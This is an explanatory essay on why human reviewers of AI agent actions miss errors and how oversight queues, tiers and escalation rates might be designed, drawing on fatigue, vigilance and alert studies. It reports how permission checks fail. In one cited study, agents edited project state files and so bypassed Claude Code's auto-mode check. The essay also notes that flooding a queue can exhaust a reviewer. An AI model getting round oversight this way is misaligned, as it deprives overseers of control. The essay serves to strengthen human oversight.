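
*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of pull requests that were merged rose steadily only for Devin, from around 60% to 80% over 32 weeks. Copilot's merge rate was stable over the 11 weeks observed. Yet Copilot's repeat reviewers showed the clearest rise in approvals, at 9.1 percentage points, while the interval for Devin's 3.8-point rise included zero. If Copilot's repeat reviewers had begun approving more bad code, its merge rate might be expected to rise, but that rate also covers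 newcomers and one-off reviewers, whose decisions could have hidden such a change.

Projects as a whole may have become more careful. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human-written level of about 14% by early 2026. The paper presents this as contrary to the habituation result, but they could both be true. A project can start sending every change to a reviewer while each reviewer looks less closely, perhaps partly because of the extra work. The paper also finds that independent review is either more or less common for agent-written code than for human-written code, depending on the debatable choice of whether to count the developer who set the agent to work as an independent reviewer.

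### Years of clinical alerts

Hospitals and clinics have much longer records, because doctors have been answering computer prompts for decades. A clinical alert reverses the roles in the shop's queue, since the doctor has a plan and the software objects to it or suggests something else. Dismissing the alert is the easy click that lets the plan continue, so it resembles Alice's approval, while accepting the alert resembles stopping a refund.

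*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. They received about 1.27 million reminders, such as for vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

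Acceptance stayed low and roughly level. The median clinician accepted 18.6% of reminders in 2010, 19.6% in 2011, 20.9% in 2012 and 18.6% in the first half of 2013. The group grew from 55 clinicians to 87, so newcomers might have masked a decline among those already in it.

Ancker and colleagues tested for a decline more directly with six reminders that the clinics introduced during the study. If repetition causes fatigue, clinicians should have accepted a new reminder most often in its first months. Only the reminder for flu vaccination in patients over 65 followed that pattern, probably because more of those patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

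That is evidence against a slow decline over months, but six reminders are not many. The clinicians were also used to reminders, typically receiving more than 4,000 a year, so they may have been dismissing the new ones out of habit from the first day, much as people clicked through an unfamiliar consent dialog that resembled a licence agreement. A decline is easier to see where acceptance starts high. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier trial of alerts about recruiting patients for research, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

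The number of reminders in a single visit mattered more than the passage of time. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. On that estimate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. The total number of patients or visits in a year made no detectable difference. These comparisons between clinicians were adjusted for how ill their patients were, but other differences between the clinicians could still explain the results.

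A Singapore hospital group recorded how long people spent on each decision, which the New York and GitHub data don't show. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, followed 1,152 physicians from the introduction of a new alert in March 2017 until December 2018. When a physician opened the record of a patient who had had a urinary catheter for a long time, the alert appeared with a question about whether the patient still needed it. Physicians took an average of 5.9 seconds to deal with their first alert and 2.4 seconds by their 60th. They dismissed 91.2% of the 66,049 alerts, and most of those dismissals took under three seconds. Senior specialists dismissed alerts as quickly as interns did.

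Some of that speed is harmless. The alert reappeared with the same wording whenever a physician opened the record, until somebody acted on it, so an average patient triggered more than 30 alerts. A physician who had considered the catheter in the morning had no reason to read the alert again in the afternoon. The alert also came at an awkward time. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they usually dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else.

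Wang, Goh and colleagues also calculated a "habit strength" for each physician, which they updated after every alert:

*H*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *H*<sub>*t*</sub> + *α*(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> − *H*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and *α* sets how quickly the habit forms. With *α* at 0.1, a physician's score rises from 0 to 0.1 after one dismissal and to 0.19 after two. Physicians with a higher score were more likely to dismiss the next alert, and to do so quickly. But the score is a running average of past dismissals, weighted toward recent ones. It would also predict the behaviour of a physician who thought carefully each time and kept reaching the same correct conclusion about the same patient. The researchers therefore claim only an association.

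Neither clinical study measured how many dismissals were mistakes, so neither gives a catch rate. Their timing results are compatible, because handling time more than halved within 60 alerts, a change that monthly acceptance rates could easily miss, and acceptance might then stay low and level for years. If refunds worked the same way, the shop would need to watch for the change from Alice's first day, since she would reach her 60th refund in the third hour.

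## Why reviewers stop looking: rival explanations and how to tell them apart

If Alice catches fewer errors by her 60th refund, her attention may have declined from watching for so long. She may also have stopped expecting bad refunds, come to trust the agent, grown used to a screen that always looks the same, or decided that careful checks aren't worth the time. The shop needs to know which, because a break might help a tired reviewer but would do little for one who has sensibly decided not to check carefully.

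### Time spent watching

In 1943, Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a hand move around a plain white background in regular steps for two hours and report the occasional double jump. Detection fell steeply over the first 30 minutes and more slowly afterwards, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) describe in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. This was the first laboratory evidence of the vigilance decrement. Later experiments found a decline after as little as five minutes, according to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, so even a short run of approval prompts might produce one.

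Psychologists still disagree about why attention declines during monitoring. Some argue that monitoring is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention, which would explain why the decline is often larger when tasks are more demanding. Others argue that people's minds wander because monitoring is dull, and more varied tasks do sometimes produce a smaller decline. The disagreement matters to the shop because mixing some difficult cases into Alice's queue should help if she is bored but make her attention worse if she is exhausted.

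The explanations also differ on what changes in the reviewer. Alice might become worse at telling bad refunds from good ones, or she might want stronger evidence before rejecting anything. One analysis that Hemmerich and colleagues review found both changes, along with more lapses of attention. Later studies using the same approach confirmed only the lapses and the demand for stronger evidence.

The psychologist Peter Hancock objects that the decrement is largely a product of experiments that force people to keep a tedious watch. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers of automated cars and people doing surveillance work show similar declines. Even so, a refund queue should be easier to monitor than Mackworth's clock. A refund stays on the screen until Alice answers, whereas a double jump is over in a moment, and people do better on vigilance tasks when they control the pace. In one study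 of mammogram reading, where the stakes were real, the ability to detect signs of cancer didn't decline with time.

Time spent on the task could explain at most why the catch rate among Anthropic's testers fell from 17% to 5%, but not why they missed so much early on.

### Decision fatigue and the parole judges

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions is tiring, so later decisions get worse. The most famous evidence for it is a study of 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) reports that two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour began each session at about 65%, fell to nearly zero and returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that tired judges chose the easier option of leaving the prisoner's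 situation unchanged. Unfavourable rulings took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable ones.

The finding depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, doubted this after examining 227 further decisions and interviewing lawyers, a judge and others involved. They argued that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually went last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that parole approvals still declined over a session after they accounted for legal representation.

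Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a rational judge could produce much the same pattern by not starting a long case just before a break. In his simulation, with five minutes left, only 12% of the cases that would end favourably were short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the others. Since 36% of all cases ended favourably, only about 13% of the cases that still fitted would end favourably. The judge need not be tired or hungry, but must have some idea of how long the next case will take, and Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew no details of upcoming cases. When Glöckner removed this foresight, a much smaller drop of roughly 15% remained, caused by the original study's exclusion of the last 5% of cases in each session.

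The effect is also suspiciously large. Glöckner puts it at 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. When 23 laboratories tried to reproduce mental depletion, they found an effect of only 0.04. In Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges*, the psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that no psychological mechanism could produce so large an effect and that people should dismiss the finding. That seems too strong, since fatigue could still have contributed part of the effect.

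Newer data suggest a smaller effect. Two of the original researchers co-wrote *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 804 newly collected rulings from the same setting. The chance of parole fell from 60% to around 30% over a session. The analysis included the cases at the end of sessions, and found little sign that lawyers or judges' planning explained the decline. Something about a case's position in the session may therefore matter, but it could be hunger or mood as easily as the effort of deciding. The data also do not show that late rulings were mistaken more often than early ones.

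*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the best test, which used data from a Swedish telephone line where nurses judge how urgently callers need care. The setting suits such a test because calls reach the nurses on duty essentially at random. The researchers committed in advance to the predictions that tired nurses would choose their own most common rating more often and would rate cases as more urgent. They compared morning-shift nurses with afternoon-shift nurses working at the same time, and calls before breaks with calls after them. In every main test, the data were at least 22 times more probable if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one.

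The result makes decision fatigue a poor default explanation for a reviewer's misses, although the nurses could have made more mistakes in both directions without changing the average rating. Andersson and colleagues also complain that researchers rarely specify in advance which choice a tired person should make. Because the easy answer was to refuse for the judges but is to approve for Alice, almost any trend could be attributed to fatigue afterward.

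Some researchers still accept the idea. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* lists the frequency and order of decisions among its causes. People have also cited the parole study to argue for using AI in courts. In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou (2022) rejects this argument because the effect is so doubtful.

### Errors that almost never appear

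Rare errors are easier to miss, even for someone who isn't tired. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by 1.80 standard deviations. Their ability to distinguish targets from other things hardly changed (an estimated difference of 0.13 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts in reluctance, which may mean that researchers left weaker results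 unpublished and that 1.80 is too high.

A leading explanation is that a searcher has two thresholds, one for how much evidence they need to decide something is a target and another for how long they look before giving up. In Alice's case, the first is how odd a refund must look before she rejects it, and the second is how long she reads before stopping. Both could change as she learns that nearly every refund is fine. Anthropic's testers could have come to expect the same of their prompts after seeing 50 harmless ones.

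Some of this reluctance is statistically justified. If half of all refunds were bad, Alice could reject any refund whose details were even slightly more likely for a bad refund than for a good one, and she would be right more often than not. When only 1% are bad, the details must be more than 99 times as likely for a bad refund as for a good one before the refund is probably bad. Stopping early is harder to defend, because she may stop before reaching the detail that would have convinced her.

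The experiments may exaggerate the problem for approval queues, because in many of them people learned after every answer whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback made the shift larger, presumably by repeatedly confirming that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, people who classify items one at a time sometimes shift in the opposite direction, and start including doubtful examples of a category as clear ones become rare. Alice also judges refunds one at a time and seldom learns whether an approval was right, so she might begin to reject refunds that are only slightly unusual.

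Reviewers may also miss rare targets partly because they get bored. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. If they are right, the low-prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement share a cause, and it will be hard to tell them apart with experiments that vary only one of them.

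### Trust in a reliable agent

Alice reviews work that a machine has already done, which wasn't the case with Mackworth's clock or Wolfe's bags. She may check less because her agent is usually right. Researchers call this complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes it as monitoring an automated system less often than one should and performing badly as a result. At an approval screen, complacency can be hard to distinguish from automation bias, but complacency concerns how often Alice looks for a failure.

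In the classic experiment, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people carried out simulated flight tasks while an automated system monitored the engine gauges for faults and sometimes missed one. People caught fewer of these missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. This suggests that a steady record is enough to make people stop checking, even if it isn't especially good.

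In their second experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch did not show this complacency, so it may depend on having something else to do. A clerk who approves refunds between phone calls would then be at greater risk than one who only approves refunds.

Reviewers may be worse at catching errors when a system is more reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people detected more failures when a system was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that people working with systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. People reviewing the work of software agents may also trust the wrong signs of quality. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful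 account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Complacency may not always be a mistake. As *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* explains, models of monitoring often assume that people look at information according to its value and the effort needed to get it. On that view, checking a reliable system less often is a sensible adaptation. To call Alice complacent, the shop would have to work out how often she ought to check, which it can't do from a missed refund alone.

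Errors are usually rare when an agent is reliable, but an experiment could separate the effect of rarity from the effect of trust in the agent. Suppose Alice reviewed two batches of refunds, each with 1% errors, and knew that clerks had prepared one and the agent the other. She would catch the same share of errors in both if rarity were the whole explanation, but fewer in the agent's batch if her trust in it mattered.

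### The same screen, the same click

Habituation depends on seeing the same form repeatedly. Brain scans of people viewing security warnings showed habituation by the second exposure, but refunds vary far more than those warnings did.

Clicking "approve" could also become a habit for Alice. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some misses of rare targets may come from a motor response bias. A person who answers "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row gets faster at giving that answer, and may give it before taking in what is on the screen. Alice would then click "approve" and notice the 480 dollars a moment too late.

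The shop can test for both habits. If it changed how the screen looks but not the refunds, habituation to the screen's look should weaken, while errors would stay as rare and checking would take as much effort as before. If it swapped the two buttons, a habit of clicking in the same place would cause a burst of wrong clicks that Alice immediately wanted to undo. The shop should disable payments during this second test.

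### When skimming pays

Alice may also skim because careful checks cost the shop more than they save. Suppose each check takes a minute and costs 50 cents in staff time, 1% of refunds are wrong, and each wrong refund loses the shop 40 dollars. Even if she caught every error, each check would save an average of only 40 cents (1% of 40 dollars).

If a wrong refund loses 400 dollars, a perfect check saves an average of 4 dollars for the same 50 cents, and skimming no longer makes sense. In general, checking is worthwhile when

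*b* × *c* × *L* > *k*

where *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate of a careful check, *L* the loss from a wrong refund and *k* the cost of the check. With a loss of 400 dollars, a check has to catch only one error in eight to pay for itself. (Wrongly refused refunds would raise that figure, because they cost the shop something too.) With a loss of 40 dollars, it can't pay unless more than 1.25% of refunds are wrong.

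The same reasoning favours quick checks over none. Comparing the refund with the price paid takes about two seconds, which costs less than 2 cents at the same rate of pay. If the comparison exposes half of the bad refunds, it saves an average of 20 cents per check, even when each bad refund loses only 40 dollars. A reviewer who weighed costs against savings would therefore always compare the two amounts and usually leave the customer's message unopened. Skipping the comparison as well would need a different explanation.

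Economists have a more general version called rational inattention, which Andersson and colleagues used to derive their predictions about tired nurses. A person weighs the mental effort of getting information against how much it might improve the decision. When the effort feels greater, the person gathers less information and relies more on prior beliefs. Alice already believes that refunds are nearly always fine, so she approves more of them when checking feels harder.

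Incentives affect attention to some extent. In the maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when correct answers paid more, and *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* reports that expecting a reward can reduce the decline in vigilance over time. But Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which rewards improved performance only briefly. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that when rewards favoured one target and frequency favoured another, frequency had the stronger effect on how people searched, which suggests that attention does not depend on value alone.

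Misses by professional searchers are harder to explain this way. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% among radiologists, who have strong reasons to look carefully. Some of the missed cancers may be almost invisible, but laboratory studies have also found the low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

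The calculation also assumes that the person deciding how closely to look bears the loss, and Alice doesn't. If the shop pays her for clearing the queue and never traces a bad refund back to her, skimming may suit her even when each bad refund costs the shop 400 dollars. Her behaviour would then be a reasonable response to a badly designed job, and telling her to concentrate wouldn't change it.

### Worse judgement or readier approval

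A falling catch rate can mean that Alice has become worse at telling good refunds from bad ones, or that she has become readier to approve both. Signal detection theory separates these. It treats every refund as producing some level of suspicion in the reviewer. Bad refunds produce more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer rejects whatever exceeds a threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, then

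sensitivity = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false rejection rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve: *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(17%) is about −0.95 and *z*(5%) is about −1.64. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two groups, in standard deviations. When sensitivity is zero, the reviewer rejects good and bad refunds equally often, which is no better than guessing.

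The fall in the testers' catch rate from 17% to 5% shows why the second rate matters. Suppose they wrongly rejected 3% of harmless commands early in the session, which is an assumption. Their sensitivity was then −0.95 + 1.88, or about 0.93. What happened afterwards depends on their later false rejections. The last column applies each rate to the shop's 198 good refunds a day:

| Situation | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Sensitivity | Good refunds rejected per day |
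|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 5.9 |
| Later, if they discriminate less well | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 5.9 |
| Later, if they are only readier to approve | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| Later, if they approve most items unread | 5% | 0.9% | 0.73 | 1.7 |

If false rejections stay at 3%, the testers have lost most of their ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they fall to about 0.5%, the testers still have that ability but need more convincing before they refuse a command. The shop could tell these explanations apart within a few days by rechecking only the refunds Alice rejected, because she would wrongly reject six a day in the first case and about one in the second.

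The last row describes testers who judge as well as before when they read a command, but now approve about 70% of commands without reading them. Both rates then fall in the same proportion, to 5% and 0.9%. In the shop, this would be hard to distinguish from a change of threshold, because the two differ by less than one wrongly rejected refund a day, which might take a month to show up. Decision times would help, because someone who approves a refund in half a second is unlikely to have read the request.

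The calculation also can't identify the cause by itself. Caruso and colleagues found that rare targets mainly raise the threshold. But a reviewer who saves effort by reading less has less information and relies more on prior beliefs, so sensitivity and false rejections could fall together. Boredom, habituation and complacency could all lead to unread approvals. If the catch rate fell while the false rejection rate held steady, that would count against most of these explanations and suggest that the reviewer was getting worse at the task itself.

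### What each explanation predicts

To identify the cause, the shop would have to change one thing at a time and see whether the catch rate responds. The explanations make different predictions for four changes it might consider:

| Explanation | Regular breaks | Fewer refunds, same share bad | Higher base rate | Better AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Catch rate recovers, at least partly | Helps if each stretch of work gets shorter | Helps only if it relieves boredom | May add to boredom |
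| Low-prevalence effect | Little change | Little change | More catches and more false rejections | A smaller share of errors caught |
| Complacency | Little change | Helps if other tasks were competing for time | More checking once she notices the errors | Less checking |
| Habituation | Partial recovery, especially overnight | Slower decline | Little change if the screen looks the same | Little direct change |
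| Economy of effort | Helps if checking feels less tiring | Helps if time becomes less scarce | More checking once it pays | Less checking, unless the remaining errors cost more |

Breaks are the best of these for separating the vigilance decrement from rarity and complacency. If Alice's catch rate recovers after 15 minutes away from the queue, neither the base rate nor the agent's reliability can explain the change, since both are the same as before. If it doesn't recover, the result is less conclusive, because the break may have been too short.

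Cutting the queue from 200 refunds to 100 would test several explanations at once unless the shop controlled what else changed. If it removed only good refunds, the base rate of errors would double to 2%, and any improvement could come from either the shorter queue or the more frequent errors. Keeping a random half of the queue would hold the base rate at 1%. The shop would also have to decide whether Alice should finish early, which would shorten the time she spends reviewing, or spend twice as long on each refund, which would make each check less rushed.

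A higher base rate should help under several of the explanations, but it has a drawback. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing misses of rare targets, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. This would be expected if people lowered their threshold for reporting a target without getting better at telling targets from non-targets.

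To test whether reviewers stop looking to save effort or because errors are rare, the shop could keep the base rate at 1% and give reviewers more reason to catch errors, perhaps a bonus for each bad refund caught. A reviewer who was saving effort should start checking more carefully, while one whose expectations depend only on how often errors appear should change much less.

Better AI is the change most likely to happen anyway, and the evidence on its effects is mixed. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that a more reliable automated system didn't make people's minds wander more, but only 16 people took part. Mitchell and colleagues recall Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 warning that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills decline. If that happened to Alice, her sensitivity would fall along with her willingness to check, and a higher base rate or a bonus wouldn't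 quickly restore her sensitivity.

Even then, the shop might lose less money. Suppose a better agent cuts the number of bad refunds it proposes from two a day to one, and Alice's catch rate falls from 50% to 25% because she checks less. She used to let through an average of one bad refund a day, and now lets through 0.75. The shop would be worse off only if the remaining errors were more expensive, which is possible if the agent has stopped making small mistakes but still makes large ones.

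## Which recommendations should reach a person, and how many

The shop's software could pay some refunds and refuse others automatically, sending Alice only the rest. The *escalation rate* is the share of proposed actions that the software sends to a person, and in Alice's queue it is 100%. A lower rate would give her more time for each refund, but she would have no chance to catch a bad refund that the software paid automatically. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

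### Automatic, notify and approve

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts agents' actions into three tiers by their impact and by how easy they are to undo. For the shop, the tiers might look like this:

| Tier | AWS's criterion | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Low risk and reversible | Adding a note to a customer's record |
| Notify | Medium risk; the action goes ahead and staff hear about it | Issuing a 10-dollar voucher that staff can cancel until the customer spends it |
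| Approve | High risk or irreversible | Refunding 480 dollars to a card |

Taken strictly, this rule would require approval for every refund, because the shop can't take back even 5 dollars without the customer's help. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) treats reversibility and impact as separate dimensions. With that distinction, the shop could let small payments go out automatically even though they are irreversible.

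Notification helps only if somebody reads the notice while the action can still be stopped or undone. The shop could hold medium-sized refunds for an hour before paying them, so that staff have time to read the notice and cancel the refund if necessary.

Huang and Zhou propose that software first block whatever a rule forbids, then allow whatever a rule permits, and send everything else to a person. An agent that tries something nobody anticipated therefore has to wait for approval. In their telecoms example, an agent may fix minor network faults without asking but has to escalate major ones. The severity of the fault is a convenient criterion, but it doesn't measure the risk of the repair, since restarting the wrong machine to fix a minor fault could cause a major one.

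Some types of action can't be sorted in advance into those that need approval and those that don't. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a web-browsing agent whose developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might open a menu or buy a plane ticket, so a language model assesses each click to determine whether it needs the user's approval.

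### When an action lands in the wrong tier

Claude Code's automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, also sorts actions into tiers. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the user's project without one, because version control usually makes those edits easy to review. The check covers most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

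Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using tasks where the user's aim was clear but the limits of the agent's authority weren't. Of 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits inside the project and so weren't checked. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions overall and 92.9% in clean-up tasks. When the usual command-line tool was missing, agents often edited the files that record a system's state, which could have the same effect as the command. Because Anthropic had sorted actions by how the agent carries them out, switching from a command to an edit inside the project bypassed the check. Sorting by effect would be safer but harder, since software would have to work out what each edit does.

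Even sensible tiers need a way to assign actions to them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* had a language model label 120 software tools by their likely consequences, such as spending or deleting. A simulated rule forbidding one kind of action missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence labels to the user reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model's confidence was usually high even when its label was wrong.

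The same study asked 35 people to do the sorting themselves by setting one rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask", which puts an action in the approve tier, for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They didn't reliably save time compared with people who approved every action individually.

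Putting too much in the approve tier also wastes reviewers' time on false alarms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a filter that wrongly flags just 1% of harmless actions produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) illustrates this trade-off with a penalty of 50 points for a dangerous action that runs unchecked and 1 point for an unnecessary interruption. If every escalation carries the 1-point penalty, the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile (*b* × *c* × *L* > *k*) applies with *L* at 50 and *k* at 1. With a perfect reviewer, the software should escalate any action that is more than 2% likely to be dangerous. With a reviewer who catches only 20% of dangerous actions, the threshold rises to 10%. An ordinary refund at the shop is 1% likely to be bad, so under these penalties the software should pay it unless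 there is another warning sign. The shop would need to set its own penalties and know Alice's catch rate, which may depend on how many refunds she has to review.

### A model of limited capacity

Turan models this dependence with a simple formula for the reviewer's reliability:

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − *C*))

The load is the number of items the reviewer has received so far, and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. Up to *C* items, the reviewer catches every bad recommendation. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points per item, to a minimum of 20%.

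Suppose Alice's capacity is 25. If she reviews all 200 refunds, she is perfectly reliable for the first 25. Her reliability then falls to 20% over the next 40 and stays there for the last 135. Her average reliability is 37.8%, so if the two bad refunds are equally likely to be anywhere in the queue, she catches about 0.76 of them a day.

If a filter sends her 40 refunds, including 90% of the bad ones, and the software pays the other 160, she catches about 1.69 bad refunds (2 × 0.9 × 0.94), because her average reliability over 40 refunds is 94%. The filter breaks even if it sends her about 40% of the bad refunds. A filter that chose 40 refunds at random would send her only 20% of them and leave the shop worse off.

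Turan ran a similar calculation on 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, escalating every action let through 57% of the dangerous ones. Escalating only the riskiest 64% let through 42%, the best result at that capacity. Escalating 64% was also best with a capacity of 10, and escalating 72% was best with a capacity of 50. These escalation rates are high partly because the software was poor at distinguishing dangerous actions from safe ones in this set.

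Turan assumed this curve rather than measuring it on people, and states that the advantage of escalating less follows directly from assuming that reviewers tire in this way. The paper also reports that its reviewers, three personas played by a language model, agreed only moderately on which actions were risky, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). Because the reviewers were simulated, this figure isn't evidence of how much people disagree.

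Different assumptions about Alice change the answer considerably:

| Alice's reliability | Caught if she reviews all 200 | Caught if she reviews the filter's 40 | Share of bad refunds the filter must pass on to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turan's curve | 0.76 | 1.69 | 40% |
| The same curve, but never below 70% | 1.50 | 1.69 | 80% |
| 17% for the first 50 refunds, then 5% | 0.16 | 0.31 | 47% |
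| Always 100% | 2.00 | 1.80 | 100% |

The third row is roughly based on Anthropic's testers, who caught few dangerous commands even early in a session. The filter nearly doubles the number of bad refunds such a reviewer catches, but most still get through. If Alice's catch rate started at 17%, the shop would gain much more from finding out why than from adjusting the escalation rate.

There is a little evidence from people. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* simulated a day with 18 agent actions, seven of which overreached. One group decided on all 18 and approved 40% of the overreaching ones. Another group decided on only the ten that a model escalated, which included all seven that overreached, and approved 46% of the overreaching ones. Removing eight harmless prompts thus didn't raise the catch rate, although it raised the share of overreaching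 actions among the prompts from 39% to 70%. A session of 18 decisions is probably too short to test fatigue, but the results contradict the assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything.

The model also assumes that bad refunds are scattered through the queue. If Alice saw the filter's 40 refunds first and then the other 160, she would catch about 1.74 bad refunds under Turan's curve, slightly more than with the filter alone. Extra refunds at the end of the queue can't make her less reliable on those she has already decided, so their only drawbacks are the time she spends on them and some wrongful rejections. A shop can sort a day's refunds this way, but a coding agent usually can't sort its requests, because they arrive one at a time and it needs an answer before it can continue.

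Limited capacity is a security problem as well, because anyone who can add requests to a queue can use up its reviewer's attention.

### Methods that learn when to ask a person

Turan credits these ideas to earlier work on "learning to defer", in which software learns which decisions to make itself and which to leave to a person. Much of this work assumed that the person was always available and equally reliable throughout the day.

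Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, added workload limits. Their method, DeCCaF, assigns alerts about possible financial fraud to a team of analysts and an automatic classifier. It estimates how likely each analyst is to judge each alert correctly, then assigns all the alerts together to minimise the expected cost of errors. Without a limit, an analyst who was better than everyone else would receive every alert. The organisation sets the limits when it uses the system, so it can change them when an analyst has a day off.

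In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. However, the simulation doesn't include fatigue, so each analyst is as reliable on the last alert before the limit as on the first.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, which treats a person's reliability as dependent on workload. In one example curve, for a session of 100 cases, a person starts at 90% accuracy, warms up to 100% after five cases and then declines toward 70%. The software counts the cases it has sent to the person and learns by trial and error how to divide the work, given that sending more cases eventually makes the person less reliable.

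FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods on four collections of images, including slides of colon tissue. It too was tested with simulated people, whose fatigue curves came from the same general family in training and testing. The results therefore show that software can plan around this kind of fatigue if it exists. A shop that wanted to use either method would first need to measure how its own reviewers' catch rates change.

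The shop would also need to measure what the filter misses. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) describes a related problem on social media, where human moderators review only the posts an algorithm sends them, so the algorithm gets no corrections on the rest. If the shop's filter sends staff 90% of bad refunds, the 160 refunds it pays automatically each day include one bad refund every five days. Staff would have to check about 800 of them to find one, but without some random checks the shop can't tell whether the filter catches 90% of bad refunds or 40%.

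### Single actions, batches and plans

The shop can also reduce the number of decisions by having Alice approve several things at once. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may be true, but there are other reasons to expect a large difference:

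- A plan contains more to object to. If a user objected to 3% of steps, independently of one another, they would reject about 39% of plans with 16 steps.
- A plan often comes before the agent knows exactly what the user wants. Once the user has corrected it, later prompts mostly ask to do things the user has already agreed to.
- Rejecting a plan may just mean asking for a revision, and the user can do so several times before accepting one. Refusing a prompt halfway through a task holds up work that is already under way.

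A rejection rate isn't a catch rate either.

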